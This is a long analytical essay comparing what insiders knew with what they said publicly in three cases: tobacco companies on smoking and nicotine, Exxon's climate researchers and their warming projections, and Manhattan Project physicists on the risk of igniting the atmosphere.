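The companies recognized that nicotine was addictive before the outside experts did. British American Tobacco had paid the Battelle laboratory in Geneva to study how nicotine acts on the body. In July 1963, Addison Yeaman of its American subsidiary, Brown and Williamson, considered the results in a memo and wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive...*).

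This is among the most quoted sentences in the tobacco archive, but Yeaman was the company's general counsel and was planning how to respond to the coming Surgeon General's report. His memo is good evidence of what Brown and Williamson's leadership had understood from its scientists, but only indirect evidence of what the scientists themselves thought. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), a study in the journal of the American Medical Association, provides some of the missing evidence. In documents from 1962 to 1984, employees of the two companies consistently treated nicotine's effect on the body as the reason people use tobacco, and in the early years company officials wrote explicitly about addiction.

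Terry's committee never saw the Battelle work. Yeaman called submitting it to the Surgeon General "undesirable" in a cable of 3 July 1963, reproduced in Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3*. The 1964 report then classified smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General's report reversed this until 1988. The committee's conclusion differed from Yeaman's partly because its definition of addiction required intoxication and harm to society, whereas he used the term loosely, but the company had still withheld relevant research from the committee.

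### The "not proven" strategy

In December 1953, the presidents of five large cigarette companies met to plan a response to the bad publicity and hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954, they and other tobacco businesses published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The advertisement, reprinted in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, promised that the industry would fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Of its 14 signatories, only C. S. Stephano of the small firm Stephano Brothers signed as a director of research.

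Some of the advertisement was defensible at the time. The signatories wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and Rutstein said something similar the same month. But he also insisted that the public should hear about the association, while the signatories encouraged readers to distrust it. They went further by adding, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." One of them was the president of R.J. Reynolds, where Teague had finished his survey less than a year before, though the president may never have read it.

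The companies kept to this position for over forty years while the evidence around it changed.

| Year | Speaker | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | George Weissman, Philip Morris executive | "Not one shred of conclusive evidence" links cigarettes to lung cancer |
| 1963 | R.J. Reynolds, writing to a schoolteacher | Medical science has been unable to establish that smoking directly causes any human disease |
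| 1971 | Joseph Cullman, chairman of Philip Morris | The company does not believe that cigarettes are hazardous |
| 1990 | R.J. Reynolds, writing to a school principal | Scientists do not know what causes the diseases reported to be associated with smoking |
| 1998 | A senior R.J. Reynolds scientist, testifying | Science has not established that smoking by itself causes disease |

Whether a claim is "proven" depends on how much evidence the speaker demands, and the industry could always demand more. When Hammond and Horn reported their results in 1955, Timothy Hartnett, the chairman of the industry's research committee, answered that statistics did not establish cause and effect. When experiments with tar produced tumours on the skin of mice, the industry's scientists objected that skin is not lung and that tar is not smoke. The industry also demanded to know which ingredient was responsible.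 James Bowling, a Philip Morris vice president, said in 1976 that the company could eliminate any hazardous ingredient if somebody identified one, "But no one ever has," although Rodgman had named several suspect ingredients in Camel smoke twenty years earlier.

By 1998 the phrase "by itself" had made the standard of proof stricter again, because it required researchers to rule out any contribution from genes, diet or polluted air. Only an experiment that randomly assigned thousands of people to smoke for decades could do that, and no ethical scientist would attempt one. Terry's committee had dealt with this problem by deciding in advance how to infer a cause from observational data. It asked how strong an association was, whether different studies agreed, whether the smoking came before the disease, how specific the link was and whether it fitted what biologists knew. The link between smoking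 and lung cancer met these criteria, but the companies never named a standard they would accept.

In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website "an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. But the following February, a representative of the company wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the website was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

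### Philip Morris's laboratory in Germany

Company lawyers had another reason to avoid biological research. They could defend a lawsuit more easily if the company had done none and so had no results to explain. But Wakeham complained in 1968 that Philip Morris often learned of damaging findings only after they were published, and the next year he proposed a laboratory to test smoke on animals. Cullman, the chairman, had "serious reservations" but would allow contract research in Europe, which he thought less likely to have repercussions at home.

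In 1970 a research institute in Cologne, INBIFO, came up for sale. Wakeham recommended it as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country", and Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary. The subsidiary paid a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, as a consultant, and he acted as go-between, passing INBIFO's results to Thomas Osdene, a research manager at Philip Morris in the United States. Staff sent cigarette samples to Cologne through Switzerland. When a researcher wrote in 1977 to suggest posting them directly, an executive reprimanded him and asked him to retrieve every copy of the letter. In a handwritten note, Osdene asked for important documents to go to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

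INBIFO's most sensitive work concerned sidestream smoke, which rises from the burning tip of a cigarette and makes up most of what bystanders breathe. In experiments on rats in the early 1980s, INBIFO's scientists found that sidestream smoke was two to four times as toxic as the mainstream smoke that smokers inhale. They wrote more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989 but appear to have published no paper about it until 1994.

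Ian Uydess, a former Philip Morris scientist, said that hardly anyone at the company knew about INBIFO either. He described an "inner company" that shared results only with those who needed them. This complicates any claim about what Philip Morris's scientists believed. Osdene had evidence on secondhand smoke that most of his colleagues lacked, so he and they could honestly have reached very different private judgments.

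### Sincere doubters and a public admission

Some people in the industry probably sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the companies, recalled that many tobacco officials in 1953 thought the cancer claims were unsubstantiated and expected science to disprove them. The best-known doubter among the scientists was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once led the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. He became scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, and by 1960 he and its advisory board had awarded about $3.5 million in grants.

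In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) set out his case to a local cancer association in New York State. Some of his points were real puzzles. Doll and Hill had found no more lung cancer among British doctors who inhaled than among those who did not, which is odd if smoke causes the disease. Americans smoked 30% more cigarettes per head than the British but had less than half the lung cancer death rate of England and Wales. Nobody had yet caused lung cancer in an animal by making it inhale cigarette smoke.

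Other points were much weaker. Little noted that estimates of a smoker's risk ranged from the same as a non-smoker's to 36 times as high, and took this as a sign of confusion. But estimates of a danger's size can vary widely even when nearly all of them show an increased risk. He also found it hard to believe that cigarettes could cause diseases "as old as the human race", but a disease can have more than one cause. The puzzle about the British has a fairly simple answer. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so the death rate reflects how much people smoked a generation earlier, and the British had taken up cigarettes sooner.

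Little's demand for experimental proof is harder to defend. In a trial that year, he testified that his committee had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved it carcinogenic. He refused to run animal experiments because, he said, they were relevant only to animals, although he had cited negative animal experiments in his speech. Yet he said much the same thing under oath as in his speech, which suggests that he believed it. The companies had also filled his advisory board without including anyone known to favour the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer. By hiring people who already doubted it, they could get honest statements of doubt.

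In 1958, Patrick O'Neil-Dunne, technical director of the British manufacturer Rothmans, broke with the industry by saying in Toronto that nobody could still refute the statistical evidence linking heavy smoking with lung cancer. A company press release called the link "established beyond all reasonable doubt", according to Time's *TOBACCO*. Rothmans had a commercial motive, because it was trying to win Canadian customers for a filter cigarette that it advertised as lower in tar. The American research committee replied that its position was unchanged, and one industry insider compared O'Neil-Dunne to "the kid in the gang who punks out". His statement makes it hard to argue that tobacco companies could not have known enough in 1958 to say the same.

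### The 2006 racketeering judgment

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits and testimony from 246 witnesses. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that they adjusted nicotine levels to keep people smoking. She also found that they had lied about low-tar cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to young people, and had suppressed research and documents. She concluded that before 1964 the companies had internally recognised the growing evidence that smoking harms health, while jointly denying it in public.

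The D.C. Circuit upheld most of this on appeal in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). According to its summary of the evidence, the companies knew by the early 1970s that smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes inhaled as much tar as before, because they took deeper or more frequent puffs. For some time, the companies understood this better than health officials did.

Kessler found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. She also found that Liggett had left the conspiracy by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. The penalties were small because an appeals court had already barred her from making the companies surrender their profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Philip Morris said the decision was "not supported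 by the law or the evidence".

R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing among other things that nobody had found that any individual had said something he believed to be false. The Court declined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The argument still points to a real limit on what the companies' papers can show, because Rodgman wrote the memos, while executives and publicists made the public statements. A company's public statements can therefore differ greatly from its scientists' private judgments even if every speaker believes what he says, as long as the speakers have not asked the chemists.

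### The size of the three gaps

Tobacco company scientists and outside scientists held almost the same views on whether smoking caused lung cancer. Teague's view in 1953 matched Rutstein's, and five years later the British visitors found that the two groups agreed. Company insiders saw more danger than outsiders did where the companies had done research that outsiders had not seen. For example, Brown and Williamson's leaders concluded that nicotine was addictive about 25 years before the Surgeon General did.

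Company scientists privately judged smoking to be far more dangerous than their companies said publicly. They rarely wrote down a numerical risk, but we can roughly estimate the gap. If they accepted something like Doll and Hill's London figures, they thought a smoker's risk of lung cancer was about 14 times a non-smoker's. The companies' public claim that cigarettes were "not injurious to health" implied no added risk. The gap opened in the 1950s and, for most companies, lasted until 1999.

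Forecast error is harder to measure because the insiders made so few numerical predictions. They were right that smoking causes cancer, but wrong to the extent that they hoped chemists could soon fix the problem by removing a few compounds. The officials who expected science to clear cigarettes were entirely wrong. Outsiders could also overestimate the harm. Ochsner predicted in 1953 that by 1970 a third to a half of men with cancer would have lung cancer, but the share in the mid-1970s was about a fifth. In his foreword to the book by LeMaistre and colleagues, the public health researcher Kenneth Warner estimates that smoking has killed between 20 and 25 million Americans since the 1964 report.

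## Exxon's climate researchers and their warming projections

Unlike tobacco chemists, who rarely put a number on the danger of smoking, Exxon's climate researchers graphed future temperatures. We can therefore compare their judgment with the work of outside scientists, the company's public statements and the warming later measured.

### The first briefings and the tanker

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon's research subsidiary, briefed the corporation's management committee on the greenhouse effect. He spoke from slides and wrote up the talk only the next year, after giving an updated version. In *The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978), he estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1 to 3°C on average and by 10°C at the poles. He reported that some biologists blamed cleared forests for much of the extra carbon dioxide. He stressed the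 models' shortcomings but warned that better ones might make the predictions worse.

Black was passing on other people's research, as he told his audience. His best-known line is that humanity had five to ten years before hard decisions about energy might become critical. He took this from a working group at an international workshop in Austria in February 1978. The group thought it was too early to limit fossil fuel use but advised against encouraging it.

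The White House had similar information. In the month of Black's first briefing, science adviser Frank Press sent President Carter a memo titled *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (1977). Press expected carbon dioxide to reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and to warm the planet by 0.5 to 5°C.

Exxon then began making its own measurements to learn how much of the world's carbon dioxide emissions the oceans would absorb. Edward Garvey, an engineer whom Exxon hired in 1978 to help the scientist Henry Shaw, described the project to Congress in his *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee* (2019). Shaw's team installed instruments on the ship *Esso Atlantic* to measure carbon dioxide in the air and surface water along its regular route between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. The difference between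 the two readings helps determine how fast the gas moves between air and sea. At its peak, the project cost Exxon more than $900,000 a year.

Columbia University geochemists Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi joined on condition that they could publish freely. In March 1979 they, Garvey and Shaw presented the plan to government scientists. One slide listed Exxon's reasons for taking part, including forming a team that could "credibly carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". Richard Werthamer, a manager who helped oversee the work, recalled that the aim was "for the company not to be the bad guy", according to Inside Climate News' *N. Richard Werthamer*. These motives were partly selfish, but they gave the scientists no reason to play down the problem, because a biased study would have given Exxon neither credibility nor a useful warning.

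When the oil market collapsed in the early 1980s, Exxon laid off staff and abruptly ended the tanker project. By then the team had published only one paper, about the instruments. The Columbia scientists later used the data in several papers on the carbon cycle.

### The company's own models

Exxon had meanwhile turned to computer models, which cost less than the tanker. Brian Flannery, an astronomer from Harvard, joined in 1980. Andrew Callegari, by then head of the carbon dioxide research, hired Martin Hoffert, a former colleague at New York University, as a consultant. Their main model calculated the balance between the heat the earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. It also estimated how quickly heat sinks into the deep ocean, which delays warming at the surface.

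The team soon had a chance to adopt a conclusion that would have suited Exxon. Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Thomas Dopplick of the US Air Force had argued that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by less than 1°C, because extra evaporation would cool the tropics. Most climate scientists expected about 3°C. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* reports that Exxon's researchers studied the mechanism and concluded that even if it did cool the tropics, average global warming would still fall within the mainstream range. This is some of the best evidence that Exxon's interests did not distort the researchers' private judgment.

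In an August 1981 memo, Roger Cohen, who ran Exxon's theoretical and mathematical laboratory, wrote that a colleague's description of the effects of warming as "well short of catastrophic" might be "too reassuring". Cohen gave that description as "our best guess" for 2030, but he thought it "distinctly possible" that later effects would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's population.

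A year later, in a letter dated 2 September 1982, Cohen summarised the company's modelling for A. M. Natkin, in the science office at headquarters. Cohen (1982) wrote that "a clear scientific consensus" had emerged in recent years that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.0 ± 1.5°C. He added that scientists agreed unanimously that this much warming would significantly change the climate. He reported that Exxon's results were "in accord with the scientific consensus", but also that a few scientists openly questioned the models and that nobody had yet measured a change in the climate.

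That November, Marvin Glaser, an environmental affairs manager, sent a 43-page primer to 15 executives and managers and asked them to keep it within the company. The primer warned of "potentially catastrophic events" and said that controlling the greenhouse effect would require "major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". But it also said that serious problems would not arise before the late 21st century and that major changes in energy use were premature. It gave the same estimate of warming from doubled carbon dioxide as Shaw's 1984 table, somewhat below the range of estimates from outside Exxon.

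### Which projections the 2023 study tested

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's projections with later temperatures. They searched the same 32 internal papers and 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes had classified in 2017. Twelve of these contained a projection of temperature over time and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were publications from 1985 to 2003. Some gave separate projections for high, central and low emissions, so the 12 documents contained 16 projections in total.

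Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, usually with outside researchers. They reproduced the other four from other sources, including the slide that Black showed in 1977 and a projection from the IPCC's 2001 summary. The 12 are not all independent of each other, because seven came from the ocean-heat model in 1985.

Supran and colleagues tested each projection in two ways. The simpler test compared the projected warming per decade with the observed warming. A good climate model can score badly on this test, because someone who correctly calculates how the planet responds to carbon dioxide may still guess wrongly how much coal and oil people will burn.

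The second test therefore measured warming relative to radiative forcing, the change in the earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other human influences cause, in watts per square metre. It used this formula:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, so the result is the implied warming from a doubling. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the researchers calculated the forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later level to the starting level. For a doubling, that is 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7.

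They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed the first test and 12 (75%) passed the second. If each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it shows, the figures are 10 of 12 (83%) and 9 of 12 (75%). The paper's summary figure of "63 to 83%" comes from these results.

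Projections with wide error bars pass the test more easily, so a pass rate alone is weak evidence of accuracy. The average warming rate is more informative. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, while 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. The insiders therefore projected slightly faster warming than the outsiders, by a ratio of about 1.05.

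### The skill score

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of "no change")

The typical error is the root-mean-square error. To calculate it, we square each error, average the squares and take the square root.

For example, suppose the planet warms by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6°C after one, two and three decades, and a scientist projected 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75°C. The errors are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15°C, and their root-mean-square is 0.108°C. A forecast of no change would have been off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6°C, with a root-mean-square of 0.432°C. The skill score is 1 − 0.108/0.432, which is 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the no-change forecast scores below zero.

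Now suppose the scientist had expected forcing to grow by 0.5 watts per square metre per decade, but it grew by 0.4. The projected response is 3.7 × 0.25/0.5, or 1.85°C, and the observed response is 3.7 × 0.2/0.4, also 1.85°C. The adjusted score is 100%, because the whole error came from the emissions forecast.

| Projections | Average skill, temperature over time | Average skill, adjusted for actual forcing |
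|---|---|---|
| All 16 reported by company scientists | 67 ± 7% | 67 ± 9% |
| The 12 that they modelled themselves | 72 ± 6% | 75 ± 5% |
| 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |
| James Hansen's three scenarios of 1988 (range) | 38% to 66% | 28% to 81% |

Hansen, a NASA scientist, presented his projections to the US Congress, and they became some of the most famous in climate science. The last row of the table gives the range of scores for his three scenarios, while the rows above it give averages, so the table doesn't show that Exxon's researchers were better forecasters than he was. The 12 projections that Exxon's researchers made themselves scored from 28% to 99%, or from 34% to 92% after adjustment, so Hansen's best and worst results are roughly comparable with theirs.

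News reports such as Fortune (2023) highlighted the 99% score, which was for the central scenario in a 1985 chapter by Hoffert and Flannery. The chapter's high-emissions scenario scored 28% and its low-emissions scenario scored 64%. At most one of the three scenarios can match what happens, so judging the model by its best score is misleading.

The projection that Black showed in 1977, the most famous warning in the Exxon papers, was the least accurate. It scored −22% because it predicted far too much warming. An assumption of no warming at all would have been closer to the temperatures of the next four decades.

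### Public statements beside the projections

In June 1988 Hansen told Congress that he was 99% confident that human-caused warming had begun. Supran later told the Senate Budget Committee that an Exxon memo had called this testimony a "critical event". That August, a public affairs manager drafted an "Exxon Position" that included emphasising scientific uncertainty, though the draft also acknowledged the scientific consensus that fossil fuels contribute to warming.

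Supran and colleagues set later public statements beside what the company's scientists had found.

| Subject | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence | Projections to 2003 had an average uncertainty of ±21%, which left no room for zero warming | In 2000, a company report said science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming |
| Climate models | A 1982 graph implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would be 1.3°C warmer than 450 | In 2015, chief executive Rex Tillerson said nobody knew the difference in effect between 600 and 450 because "the models simply are not that good" |
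| Global cooling | In 1977, Black showed a graph of a "super-interglacial" hotter than any time in 150,000 years | In 1997, chief executive Lee Raymond said that some of those now warning of warming had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| When warming would be detectable | Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 gave a median date of 2000, give or take five years | In 2004, an advertisement said uncertainties still limited objective measurement of the human role |
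| Limits on emissions | Five studies from 1982 to 2005 implied that people could emit 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100 and stay near 2°C | The researchers found no warning to investors or the public |

In 2015, Tillerson said that nobody knew the answer to a question his own company had calculated an answer to in 1982. He could reasonably have distrusted a simple model from 1982, but by 2015 decades of better models and measurements supported it. The 2004 advertisement is also hard to defend, because the IPCC had announced in 1995 that human influence on the climate was detectable, and Exxon's scientists had predicted a range of dates for detection that included 1995.

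Raymond's remark about an ice age was literally true, since about 14% of the relevant scientific papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling, but it misleadingly implied that scientists had once been as sure of cooling as they now were of warming. The row on emissions is the weakest of the five, because Exxon did not say anything false and some of the studies appeared in journals that investors could read.

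### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil argues that its critics leave out the doubts in its scientists' papers. Ken Cohen, a vice president, wrote in 2015 that the company had understood "from the outset" that climate change was "an enormously complicated subject". *The Exxon Climate Papers* (May, 2016), a blog post that defends the company, quotes his statement.

The company's lawyers made the argument in more detail in December 2020, when they asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by Massachusetts. In *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, one of them listed passages that the state had left out of its account of seven internal documents, and some of the omissions were serious. Massachusetts had accused Exxon of describing the effects of warming as akin to "nuclear holocaust or world famine", but the 1980 memo reported the view that warming was "not as significant to mankind" as either. The state also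 had not disclosed that a summer intern wrote the 1979 study it quoted.

The omitted passages make the scientists look less alarmed, but not much closer to the company's later public position. Most of the passages concern how soon the harm would come, how bad it would be and whether governments should act yet. The intern expressed the most doubt, writing that only more research would show "if a problem truly exists". None of the passages suggests that burning fossil fuels would leave the climate unchanged.

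Many of these reassurances also came from outside the company. The comparison with nuclear holocaust came from a workshop sponsored by a scientific society and the US Department of Energy. When Shaw told colleagues in 1984 that society had time to adapt, he cited studies by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Academy of Sciences. Exxon's scientists therefore seem to have shared outside experts' worries and their lack of urgency.

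### Whether this was secret knowledge

The strongest objection to the slogan "Exxon knew" is that everyone else in the field knew too. Eight of the 16 projections were published. Of the eight in internal memos, Exxon's staff copied three from published research, and four came from the model that Hoffert and Flannery described in print that same year. The remaining one, the 1982 graph that Tillerson's remark contradicts, is the only projection that Exxon's staff made on their own and kept inside the company.

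That graph scored 82% for skill but narrowly failed the first consistency test. Its skill score falls to 37% after adjustment, probably because its errors in the forcing and in the planet's response to it had partly cancelled out. The one projection that Exxon could have kept secret was therefore no better a guide for its executives than the public literature.

Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon "knew as much" as academic and government scientists, not that it had secret foreknowledge. This is enough to support a charge of deception, because a company can mislead the public about published findings, and most customers do not read scientific papers. Exxon also cannot easily say that it relied on its own experts' doubts, since those experts had checked the mainstream view and agreed with it.

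The accuracy of the scientists' projections has received more attention than it warrants as evidence that Exxon's statements contradicted their judgment. If the planet had warmed half as much, the projections would have been less accurate, but the contradiction would have been just as great. Their accuracy does show that the scientists were competent.

### Whether the scientists changed their minds

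A company could honestly change its public position if its scientists changed their minds first. The best-known Exxon scientist to change his mind is Roger Cohen, who wrote the 1982 letter. According to Inside Climate News' *Roger Cohen*, he retired in 2003 and wrote five years later that he had been "appalled at how flimsy the case really is". He joined the board of the CO2 Coalition, a group that defends carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. He also helped lead a campaign to weaken an American Physical Society statement that the evidence for warming was "incontrovertible".

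The reports that Cohen became a sceptic are therefore correct, but by his own account he was still "well convinced" when he retired that the IPCC's case was "very tight". His later doubts cannot explain what Exxon told the public in the 1990s. They also don't fit the theory that scientists believe whatever their salary depends on, because he held the mainstream view while Exxon employed him and abandoned it only after he left. However, he gave this account after changing his mind, and people who have changed their minds may exaggerate how sure they used to be.

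Flannery is a harder case because he stayed and became the company's chief scientist. By the early 1990s he was a prominent sceptic. In a 1999 paper based on a speech to Exxon's European affiliates, he wrote that "the jury is still out" on any measurable link between human activity and the climate. In a later interview, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader*, he said the company had worried in the 1980s about simplistic and drastic regulations. He may have come to doubt the science because he disliked the policies, or he may have been speaking for his employer.

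Exxon also showed signs of caution before 1990. Duane Levine, a research manager who had received a copy of Cohen's 1982 letter, complained in a 1989 internal document about a "rush by some participants in the greenhouse debate". But very few internal papers from the 1990s are public, so nobody can reliably tell what Exxon's scientists privately believed when the company was most sceptical in public. The best substitute is what they published. All four of the company's own projections from 1994 to 2003 show continued warming.

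### The lawsuits

Exxon's papers have become evidence in dozens of lawsuits by American cities, counties and states. New York City attached a chart from the 1982 primer to its complaint in January 2018, and Connecticut included Cohen's 1982 letter in its *Key documents from Connecticut climate case*. When the 2023 study appeared, Patrick Parenteau, a retired law professor, called it "a stick of dynamite" for such cases. Supran and Oreskes, who co-wrote the study, have advised lawyers in climate cases without pay, and Oreskes was once a paid consultant to a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil. They disclosed this work in the paper and said the firm had no role in the research.

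The Philippines' Commission on Human Rights concluded in 2022 that large fossil fuel companies, including ExxonMobil, had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science. It said this might be grounds for liability.

The most important American case began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor for local damage from climate change. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The companies, backed by the Trump administration, argued that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar state courts from awarding damages for global emissions. Drugmand's *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Boulder's lawyer replied, "It's about deception and about producers".

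Several justices seemed sceptical of the constitutional argument, but Brett Kavanaugh pointed to earlier rulings that limit what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. Some also asked whether the Court should hear the case before the Colorado courts had finished with it. Samuel Alito has recused himself, so a 4–4 split is possible.

The Court had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Its ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). The ruling will not settle whether Exxon deceived anyone. Boulder's case has not reached trial, so no jury has weighed the memos against the company's advertisements.

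## Manhattan Project physicists on atmospheric ignition and the use of the bomb

Researchers can compare Exxon's projections with those that university climatologists published at the time, but they can't do the same for the Manhattan Project. The US Army kept it secret until August 1945 and had recruited many of the physicists best able to judge its dangers, so there were almost no outside experts to compare the insiders with. The insiders did disagree among themselves, however, about the risk that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and the risk that using it on Japan would start an arms race.

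### How the ignition worry arose

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley, California. They were already considering a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Emil Konopinski suggested there that tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could be used as fuel. Edward Teller asked whether a bomb hot enough to fuse hydrogen might also fuse the nitrogen in the air.

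Hans Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe calculated how readily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was quickly convinced. Oppenheimer had meanwhile taken a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and was on holiday in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite. But when the army exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse.

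By the time of the test, most of the physicists seem to have stopped worrying. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets beforehand on whether the atmosphere would ignite. Bethe said that the possibility never crossed his mind that morning, and that he was afraid a part he had helped design would make the bomb fizzle. But James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash was so much longer and brighter than he expected.

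### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the problem in 1943, but the well-known version is Los Alamos report LA-602, which they completed with Cloyd Marvin in August 1946. They analyzed the problem much as one would analyze an ordinary fire, which spreads only if the burning material releases heat faster than it loses it.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" first calculates the energy gained. It judges the most dangerous reaction to be one in which two nitrogen nuclei rearrange into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), more than the alternatives. It assumes every reaction would release this much. Because there were no measurements of how often the nuclei react, its most pessimistic version assumes that any two that touched would do so. Real nuclei usually repel each other before they touch,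 because both carry a positive charge.

The energy loss comes mainly from electrons. In very hot air, electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these rays, so their energy escapes and the heated region cools. The report compared the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. The physicists found that it was always above 1 but fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). Even under the pessimistic assumptions, the air would lose at least 16 units of energy for every 10 it gained. They called the shrinking margin a "disquieting feature".

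They then asked whether a bomb could make the air that hot. The particles from each reaction travel a long way through air, so a small hot spot would lose them before they could heat their surroundings. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across. Even if every atom of fuel split and all the energy went into the air, this would take over a thousand tonnes of fuel, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In such a large fireball, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy, a process called Compton scattering.

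"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a "distant probability" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

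Five months earlier, Bethe (1946) had told the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins". This sounds far more confident than LA-602's safety factor of 1.6 because the two statements refer to different temperatures. Bethe estimated that air around a real bomb reaches about a million degrees, roughly one hundred-thousandth of the temperature at which LA-602 found its narrowest margin. At a million degrees, nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse. The public and private conclusions were therefore close, though the secret report admitted more doubt about the argument. Bethe also told readers that scientists must repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb.

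Later experiments supported the conclusion. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the reactions, but did not tell the young physicists who used it what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, simulated a 375-megaton explosion, assuming that nitrogen nuclei were five times as likely to react as their size suggests. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) reported that the reactions soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, and called ignition "completely impossible".

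### Compton's limit and Bethe's denial

Compton's limit of three in a million and the slightly lower calculated risk both come from Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine article. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes her account and Bethe's reply that ignition was impossible.

There is some reason to believe Buck, since Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and, as AI Impacts points out, never disputed it. However, she was describing a conversation about events at least fourteen years earlier, and Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton. Compton gave a stricter rule in his memoir, quoted in Kuznick (2023), where he wrote that if a bomb might ignite the sea or air, "these bombs must never be made."

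It is also unclear how anyone could have calculated the figure. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, and contains no probability of ignition. Buck's article is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the project estimated the risk at just under three in a million. It is somewhat better evidence that Compton thought a small enough risk would be acceptable. AI Impacts calculates that his limit would have meant an expected 7,000 deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, without counting future generations.

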